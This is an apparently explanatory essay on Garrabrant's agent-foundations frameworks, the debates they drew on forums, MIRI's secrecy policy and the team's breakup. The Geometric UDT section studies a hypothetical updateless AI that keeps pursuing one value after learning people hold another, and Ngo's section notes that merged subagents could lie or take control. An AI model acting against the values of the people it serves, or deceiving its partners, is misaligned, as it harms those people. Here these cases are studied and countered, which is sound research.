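The couple in Garrabrant's example plan to choose Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job in California, but they would choose Boston if the job had never been a possibility. Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that people cannot make such choices if they carry out their plans and base each choice only on what can still happen.

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) points out that giving up the second principle is enough to avoid losing money to the bookmaker, who profits only from people who abandon their plans. In 1990 Edward McClennen defended sticking to one's plans, which he called resolute choice.

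Geometric agents need to judge whole plans in advance, because otherwise they can make choices that leave everyone worse off in expectation. Suppose a coin toss will give Ann 9 and Ben 1 after heads, and the reverse after tails, but once they see the coin they can switch to 4 each. Switching raises the product of their payoffs from 9 to 16 after either result, so they always switch if they consider only what can still happen. Each then gets 4, instead of an expected 5 without switching. If they judge the whole plan in advance, they choose not to switch, because the product of their expected payoffs is 25 rather than 16.

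In the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a dilemma for resolute choosers, which he credits to Johan Gustafsson. When the time comes to carry out her plan, a resolute chooser may act against her current preferences, which seems irrational, or she may have changed her preferences to fit the plan, in which case she is no longer defending the original ones.

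Garrabrant's account of the couple suggests an answer. Because they are updateless, they do not wish for Boston when the job falls through. This makes them consistent, but someone has to accept a worse outcome. In the coin example, Ben gets 1 after heads when he could have had 4, because the coin might have landed tails.

Another commenter thought Alice and Bob could both do better with an insurance contract: if the job fell through, Bob would more than compensate Alice for moving to Boston. Garrabrant agreed that if one of them can compensate the other at a fixed rate, the couple should maximise the sum of their utilities and make a side payment. He had chosen a large decision so that payment would not obviously work. His case against the independence axiom is therefore weaker when people can easily pay each other.

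In a December 2022 comment on *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, Garrabrant made the broader claim that every argument for utility he knew of assumed that people who observe something stop caring about the worlds where they would have observed something else. But an agent can reject this assumption and still accept expected utility. Updateless decision theory, in its usual form, maximises expected utility as judged before any observation, according to a summary on the forum's page for *Open-Minded Updatelessness*. Being updateless makes it safe to break the independence axiom, but an agent still needs a reason to break it, and Garrabrant's reason is fairness.

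### Buchak's theory of risk

A commenter compared the series with the work of the philosopher Lara Buchak, who also defends breaking the axiom. Maurice Allais published a standard case in 1953, a pair of choices in which most people prefer A to B and D to C.

| Gamble | Nothing | €1 million | €5 million | Value by Buchak's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% | 0.990 |
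| C | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0.012 |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.020 |

No utility function gives both preferences. If receiving nothing has utility 0 and €1 million has utility 1, preferring A to B requires €5 million to have a utility below 1.1, and preferring D to C requires a utility above 1.1.

Buchak's method starts with the utility of the worst result, then adds each step up in utility to a better result, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. In the last column, the weight is the square of that chance and €5 million has a utility of 2. B, for example, gets 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1, or about 0.990. These values match most people's choices.

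By this method, a gamble is never worth more than its best outcome or less than its worst, so Buchak's agent would not prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes. Garrabrant noticed the difference after listening to an interview with her. Buchak's agent breaks the axiom because of its attitude to risk, even if it has only one set of aims, whereas Garrabrant's breaks it because it has several. With a single utility function, Garrabrant's agent would maximise expected utility and could not make the Allais choices.

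### Fuller descriptions of the outcomes

Thornley defends the axiom against the Allais choices by describing the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after giving up a certain million is more disappointing than getting nothing when that was likely all along. If these are different outcomes, the preferences don't break the axiom.

A commenter on the series proposed the same treatment for the couple, with a utility function that depends on the city and on whether Bob got the job offer, but this doesn't reproduce their choices. If they must choose one city outright, then with the utilities in the earlier table they plan on Atlanta when Bob's chance of the job is above 1 in 9 and on Boston when it is below. The proposed function ranks the two cities in the same order whenever Bob doesn't get the job, whether his chance had been 5% or 80%. Keeping the axiom would require counting the probability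 of an event that didn't happen as part of the outcome.

One can do that, but the axiom then excludes very little. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, no behaviour could break the axiom if an outcome can include any fact about its context. Thornley's version is easier to defend, because the person actually feels the disappointment. The corresponding claim about the couple would be that Alice feels wronged if they move to Boston, which is possible but not part of Garrabrant's story.

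Some readers doubted that a couple has preferences. One said that a rule for settling disagreements between people is a decision procedure, and that calling it a form of rationality confuses readers. Garrabrant asked why Bob should be able to have preferences if the couple can't. His question has some force if a person is also made up of parts that want different things, as the later work on coalitions assumes.

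### Theorems about weights

If Ann and Ben are dividing $100 and each values every dollar equally, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities either gives all the money to one of them or is indifferent between all splits. Maximizing a geometric average with weights of 30% and 70% gives Ann $30 and Ben $70. *Total utilitarianism is fine* makes the general point that when the best achievable combinations of utilities lie on a straight line, a geometric average can pick out any point on it.

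An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. A forum contributor proved a related result, that for any efficient outcome giving everybody a positive utility, some set of weights makes it the best one by the geometric rule. The proof uses a flat surface that touches the set of achievable utility combinations at that outcome, with all the others on or below it. Weights are then chosen so that the outcome has the highest geometric average on the surface. Since the average rises with every person's utility, no combination below the surface can do better.

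In the earlier holiday example, Ann values the beach at 10 and Ben values the mountains at 1. A 30% chance of the beach gives them expected utilities of 3 and 0.7, and the weights that select it are 30% for Ann and 70% for Ben. Other weights would select a 90% chance. The theorem therefore shows that the rule is flexible, but not which weights are fair. Unless the weights are chosen in advance, the rule requires only that the outcome be efficient.

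### Rebuilding the theory from small parts

In December 2025 a contributor who had found Garrabrant's explanation hard to follow rebuilt the theory step by step, starting from a set of agents that each maximise expected utility. The agents bargain by Nash's rule, with larger exponents for those with more votes, and the group then acts as a single geometric agent. The contributor also derived Kelly betting from Thompson sampling by letting the agent divide its money between actions instead of picking one at random.

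The exercise showed that bargaining does not work the same way at every scale, which is a problem for groups of groups. The contributor thought Garrabrant hoped it would, the way Kelly betting does, since Kelly bettors can pool their money without changing the total bet. Suppose two societies are considering a joint project, and each scores a plan by the product of its own members' gains. Without the project, the first society's score is 2 and the second's is 1.

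| Plan | First society's score | Second society's score | Product of scores | Product of improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 9 | 27 | 1 × 8 = 8 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 25 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

The members choose X if they all bargain together, but Y if the two societies bargain as units, because each society measures its gain against what it could achieve alone. The contributor left open which grouping is right and how factions would form.

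Another open question is whether geometric agents could be built entirely from parts simpler than expected-utility maximisers. The contributor tried parts that each count one thing, such as dollars or bananas. If every action yields only one kind of thing, an agent with ten such parts, equally weighted, takes each action a tenth of the time and never concentrates on any of them. Garrabrant had warned that groups that are too small produce this result.

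### Bargaining between hypotheses about values

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) uses Nash bargaining to fix a problem with updateless agents. Suppose people value either rainbows or puppies, with even odds, and an AI system will soon find out which. Filling the world with the thing people value is worth 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. Normally an updateless system would find out and act on the answer, for an expected value of 95.

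Now suppose that people who value one thing would also value it in the possible world where people want the other. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 100, while acting on the answer is still worth 95. The system therefore makes rainbows even after it learns that people value puppies.

Demski instead has the two hypotheses bargain. The system maximises the product of their gains over what each would get from a system that updates on what it learns. This rules out always making rainbows, because the puppy hypothesis would get 0 instead of 90. A reader objected that if both hypotheses care equally about every world, rainbows are the better choice. Demski answered that people have some true values, even if they don't know which, and that bargaining protects those values whichever they are.

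Demski calls the connection with Garrabrant's series "a bit weak", because the chosen policy still maximises expected utility for some prior probabilities, though not the system's own. The method also fails if two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. No policy can then benefit both, so the product of gains is always zero and the system has no reason to prefer policies that benefit the remaining hypotheses.

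### Coalitions of subagents

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, cites Garrabrant's rejection of the independence axiom in his work on what he calls coalitional agency. He wants one theory that covers people, companies, countries and the parts of a mind, and that treats every agent as made of smaller agents that cooperate and compete. John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s that if a group and all its members maximise expected utility, then under reasonable-looking assumptions the group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Ngo thinks this makes joining such a group too risky. If Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, the sum is highest when one of them gets all of it, unless every split scores the same. They could toss a coin for the cake, but the loser would have a strong incentive to break the deal.

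One reader replied that rational agents would still merge this way, because if no other deal is better for both, the deal maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. They would need at most a coin toss to choose the weights. Ngo answered that this assumes the agents can trust each other. Each could lie about what it wants, and whoever controlled the merged agent could stop caring about the other.

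Ngo therefore looks for procedures that give each member the best result if they follow them honestly, such as one person cutting a cake and the other choosing a piece. For beliefs, he proposes a prediction market among the subagents, modelled on logical induction. For actions, he proposes an auction like the one Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer designed, and for values, a vote. Nash bargaining might help the members choose among such procedures, but he has not worked this out. He describes the theory as vague and tentative, and has asked for collaborators with strong mathematical skills.

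## Why the frameworks found few users

Ngo borrowed ideas from logical induction and geometric rationality but did not use the theorems. Most people who took up Garrabrant's work did the same.

In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant asked for collaborators and for a decent-sized group of users on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for researchers. He wanted people to do "normal science" with the theory, meaning research that takes the framework for granted.

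By that standard Cartesian frames failed, since only one later research paper seems to build on them. But there were few possible users. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for a conference on the mathematics of agency at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with about 35 attendees. If one in five of them used frames, that would be seven users.

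Garrabrant also wrote that he cared more about the new perspective than the mathematical structure, so readers who absorbed the perspective without writing down a frame would count for something. Similarly, a MIRI employee claimed in the comments on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025) that many of the agent foundations team's ideas had become foundational to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee gave no examples, and this kind of influence is hard to check.

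### No results about trained networks

While Garrabrant was publishing his frameworks, most AI research shifted to trained neural networks. None of the frameworks has a theorem that an engineer could use to learn something about a particular network.

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) acknowledges that machine-learning researchers don't use logical induction, and adds that they are "not supposed to". Logical induction gave a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could write down a few years earlier. MIRI called such progress deconfusion and valued it more than any particular algorithm or theorem in the logical induction paper.

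Garrabrant told Filan in 2021 that he sometimes thought his work on embedded agents wouldn't be useful and that he should do something else. At other times he noticed that more practical questions ran into the same obstacles. His example was myopia, which means building an AI system that doesn't look far ahead. Filan suggested making a system that optimises only for the next ten seconds of physical time. Garrabrant answered that nobody can generally tell what a system is trying to do, so nobody could check whether it was optimising for the next ten seconds. He thought factored sets might help with that one day, by identifying the concepts a system uses.

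The lack of practical results explains why engineers ignored the frameworks. It is a weaker explanation for the forum readers Garrabrant was addressing, since many of them enjoyed abstract theory and already used an abstract model of agents, the agent-environment model. That model has one practical advantage over frames, because engineers use it directly when they train a system by reward.

### Forum posts and academic papers

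As of June 2021, Garrabrant had released all his work on factored sets through LessWrong, and he told Filan that he meant to keep posting there. Frames and geometric rationality also began as forum posts, and few academics were likely to look for them there. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment research as "very fringe".

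In its 2018 update, MIRI complained that no AI venue welcomes a paper whose main message is that its authors used to be confused about something and are now a little less so. Such a message usually sounds obvious once stated, so it is hard to present as an impressive result.

Logical induction is some evidence that publication format matters. It had a full paper from the start and a conference version within a year, and it has the most academic successors. But Mercier and colleagues didn't cite it when they worked on a closely related problem almost ten years later. The philosophers' version of Cartesian frames doesn't seem to have brought that theory many users. Geometric rationality, which Garrabrant published only as posts, has drawn more later work than frames.

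Above all, the format cannot have put off the members of the two forums, who were the audience Garrabrant named.

### Difficulty

Readers' votes suggest that many people stopped after the first post on Cartesian frames. It has 157 points, while the eleven that followed have between 20 and 62, and six of those have 35 or fewer. The drop begins with the second post, which introduces category theory. Later posts in a series often get fewer votes, so the mathematics may not have caused the drop, but the figures are consistent with what Shah and Pace wrote about their own reading.

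Factored sets are easier to start learning, and a reader who knows what a set is can follow most of the proofs. Garrabrant had worked out much of a category-theory version but left it out, partly to avoid adding prerequisites to a theory that has almost none.

Factored sets are hard to picture. Filan pointed out that Pearl's causality and Einstein's relativity both come with helpful drawings, whereas factored sets have few. Garrabrant thought this was because he refused to start from a list of variables. A causal graph of ten yes-or-no variables has ten nodes. Those variables have 1,024 combinations of values, and in Garrabrant's theory every partition of these combinations counts as a variable. The number of partitions has nearly 2,000 digits.

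### Tools people already had

Garrabrant told Filan that he still pictured a Pearl-style graph when he worked through one of his own examples of inferring time from a factored set. He couldn't picture conditional orthogonality as well as d-separation, even though conditional orthogonality has a shorter definition. He called this a bad sign, but not a very strong one, because the theory was new.

Habryka reported the same habit when he later reviewed the theory. Christiano's comparison suggests that the habit persisted because researchers who already used graphs could extend them to fit the same data, so they gained little by switching unless they cared about the definitions.

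Cartesian frames competed with the agent-environment model, which Garrabrant himself went back to in his 2022 post on Thompson sampling. Geometric rationality brings together Kelly betting, Nash bargaining and Thompson sampling, but anyone can use these without adopting the theory that connects them.

Logical induction had weaker competition. In 2016 no other method both followed known logical relations and learned from observed regularities, and logical induction became the most used of the four frameworks. The strength of the competition therefore explains differences in use that the lack of practical results does not.

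Finite factored sets have an advantage over Pearl's causal models when some variables are functions of others. But researchers who met this problem in raw data kept using Pearl's models because they had a method for finding the underlying factors in data, which Garrabrant lacked.

### Going back to deeper assumptions

Garrabrant told Filan that Demski's work tends to look directed at its goal, while he would "just keep going backwards into the abstract". When the pieces of a theory don't fit together, Garrabrant asks what they are made of and starts again at that more basic level.

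Garrabrant soon followed Cartesian frames with a more basic framework, finite factored sets. The last post of the Cartesian frames series appeared on 11 November 2020, and the talk on factored sets reached the forum on 23 May 2021. Anyone who had answered his call for collaborators on Cartesian frames would have had about six months to work with them before the newer framework appeared.

He had also been working mostly alone. In June 2021 he told Filan that he had done so for the past year and that it had been good for him. He said he had previously made the mistake of averaging his opinions with those of the people around him, which dampened his ideas. He knew that working alone also meant losing the feedback that keeps ideas grounded. That year included the autumn when he was asking for collaborators and holding office hours.

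Garrabrant meant to stop searching for deeper foundations once he had finite factored sets. He considered the core of the theory correct enough for his purposes and was working on the presentation so that people could use it without thinking too much about it. He hoped to carry over much of Cartesian frames, and he thought extending the theory to infinite sets had a fair chance of leading to applications in physics. But by the end of 2022 he had turned to geometric rationality.

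A theory can survive its inventor's loss of interest if someone else continues the work. Demski kept working on logical induction, and Mayer extended factored sets. Nobody did this for Cartesian frames, which have the least later literature of the four frameworks. Garrabrant's habit of losing interest therefore probably did the most harm there, although it's also possible that nobody pursued frames because there was too little to do with them.

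### MIRI's closed research policy

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit.

One reason was MIRI's fear that publishing its ideas would help people build dangerous AI sooner. MIRI thought it could not tell in advance whether its research would produce harmless ideas or ones that sped up AI development. The update illustrates this with two older ideas. Interval arithmetic replaces each computed number with a lower and an upper bound, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing an idea like that is harmless. Probability theory also began as a way to reason clearly, but it became central to the invention of machine learning.

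It also thought that secrecy would help its researchers think. They had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to consider, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group.

Finally, MIRI saw little demand for explanations. When its staff were excited about logical induction, most people in the field looked at them "kind of funny". In the update, MIRI compared its unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's journals, which practical scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. It acknowledged that collaboration would be harder for outside researchers working on the same problems, and considered this a real drawback.

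Garrabrant published frames, factored sets and geometric rationality openly after the policy began, so the policy did not hide the frameworks. Around the time of the announcement, MIRI listed recent public work on agent foundations in a fundraising post and directed newcomers to exercises Garrabrant had released on fixed points, the mathematics behind logical induction's prices.

Secrecy may still have indirectly kept people from using frames. Garrabrant introduced them partly to offer a new perspective on other MIRI researchers' work. Those colleagues were his most likely first users, but most of their work stayed internal, so outsiders would have seen few examples of frames in use. MIRI also encouraged its staff to treat exposition as a secondary priority. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has published evidence that his colleagues used frames much in private.

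Demski thinks the policy slowed the research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he writes that secret work lacks the feedback public work gets, and that some people at MIRI disagreed with him about how much this matters. Secrecy had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he planned to work more openly. He had also never been clear about what would happen if the team found something good enough.

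### The end of the team

MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had set up the team and sponsored it within the institute. As AI advanced, they grew more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time.

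MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group that would raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the reason. MIRI (2024) reported that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, because it had received large donations in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its alignment research. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and it expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, up from $5.6 million in 2024. By the end of 2024 it was trying to persuade governments and the public to halt the development of the most advanced AI, and it planned to hire more people for communications and policy research.

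In the comments on the forum copy of MIRI's newsletter, an employee explained that MIRI's leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee thought the research did more good than harm. One reader found the decision strange for an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development, since the benefit of a pause is the time it gives for research like this. Another had drafted an open letter against the team's split from MIRI, but decided after talking to the team that its members would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work.

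No such organisation took them all in. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied for a grant on behalf of several former members but received only a small amount. People continued to apply for money individually.

Demski had been without a job for a little over a month when he wrote about leaving. The process that led to the decision, and then grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He set up a page where readers could pay him monthly. He described how his fundraising went in a later Manifund appeal, *Understanding Trust*. The monthly payments came to about $2,000. The funder SFF gave him $10,000 and then turned down his full application. A private donor promised about $100,000, but finding a way to transfer it took around six months and some lawyers.

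Demski studies when an agent that could rewrite itself would keep its safety-relevant properties. He uses logical induction because an agent has to trust a future self whose decisions it cannot work out in advance. The team has one limited theorem of this kind, which a colleague proved. Apart from his students, he knows of nobody else still working on the problem. The employee who commented on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser nevertheless called the team a "slam dunk at the time".

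Garrabrant's paper on factored space models came out six months after he left. It was aimed at users of causal graphs, most of whom his forum posts had not reached.

### Whether foundational work needs time

Defenders of such work say that ten years is too soon to judge it. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the field as not quite mathematics and not quite science, because it studies agents, which are real, almost entirely by mathematical methods. Altair cannot think of an experiment that would help, and compares the field to the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing worked out what computing machines can and cannot do, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Researchers also developed much of the theory of quantum computing before they had quantum computers.

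A commenter objected that such stories are a biased sample, because people remember the abstract mathematics that later proved useful and seldom hear about the much larger amount that never did. Computation may also have been unusually easy to define neatly. A theory of agents ought to apply to people and to current AI models, and researchers can test it on both.

Another commenter listed more successes that began in thought, including Einstein's thought experiments on simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an irregular crystal. The commenter added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that counting failures leaves out how much the few successes were worth. The critic replied that these ideas succeeded because scientists then checked them against observations.

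The objection is stronger against some of Garrabrant's frameworks than others. The main result of logical induction is a proof about what is possible, and no experiment could add to it. Finite factored sets involve a claim about data, which somebody could test on a real dataset where the order in time is known.

Patience is also risky if powerful AI arrives soon. Demski concedes that abstract research of this kind often takes decades to yield concrete applications, and that many people expect superintelligence within a few years. He responds that more people should be doing such research.

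### Leaving the work to AI

A different answer is that AI systems could finish the research. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people could direct future AI systems to develop even a hopelessly incomplete theory. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about what to study. On this view, partial progress on agent foundations was worth making even if people alone would have needed decades to make it useful.

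Readers disagreed about who would give the instructions. One thought AI companies would spend their computing power only on research their leaders respected, so theorists should first build credibility. Another answered that outsiders could use the models the companies sell. That depends on the companies continuing to sell their best models, which some readers doubted.

Another reader agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines make such work about ten times less valuable. It takes time away from work on existing systems or on policy, and a mistaken theory could send the AI in the wrong direction.

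Early reports from people who tried using language models for agent foundations research were discouraging. In reply to the forum question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (March 2026), a researcher reported that a colleague, David Lorell, tried to give a model a task about once a day. He found the models good at finding known facts, and they could occasionally combine a few of them to complete a technical but conceptually simple proof. For anything new they were almost always useless, because they produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. When somebody later asked about newer models, Lorell was still testing them and had so far seen improvement mainly in what the older ones already did fairly well.

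AI models have since become much stronger at mathematics, so the verdict on proofs is out of date. Some of Garrabrant's open problems on factored sets, such as limiting the size of the models that a program must check, are now good candidates for AI models to attempt, because the problems are precisely stated and a computer can check a proposed proof.

A theorem prover can establish what follows from a definition of time or observation, but somebody still has to judge whether the definition is good. Garrabrant left Cartesian frames because he was dissatisfied with an assumption, not because a theorem turned out to be false.
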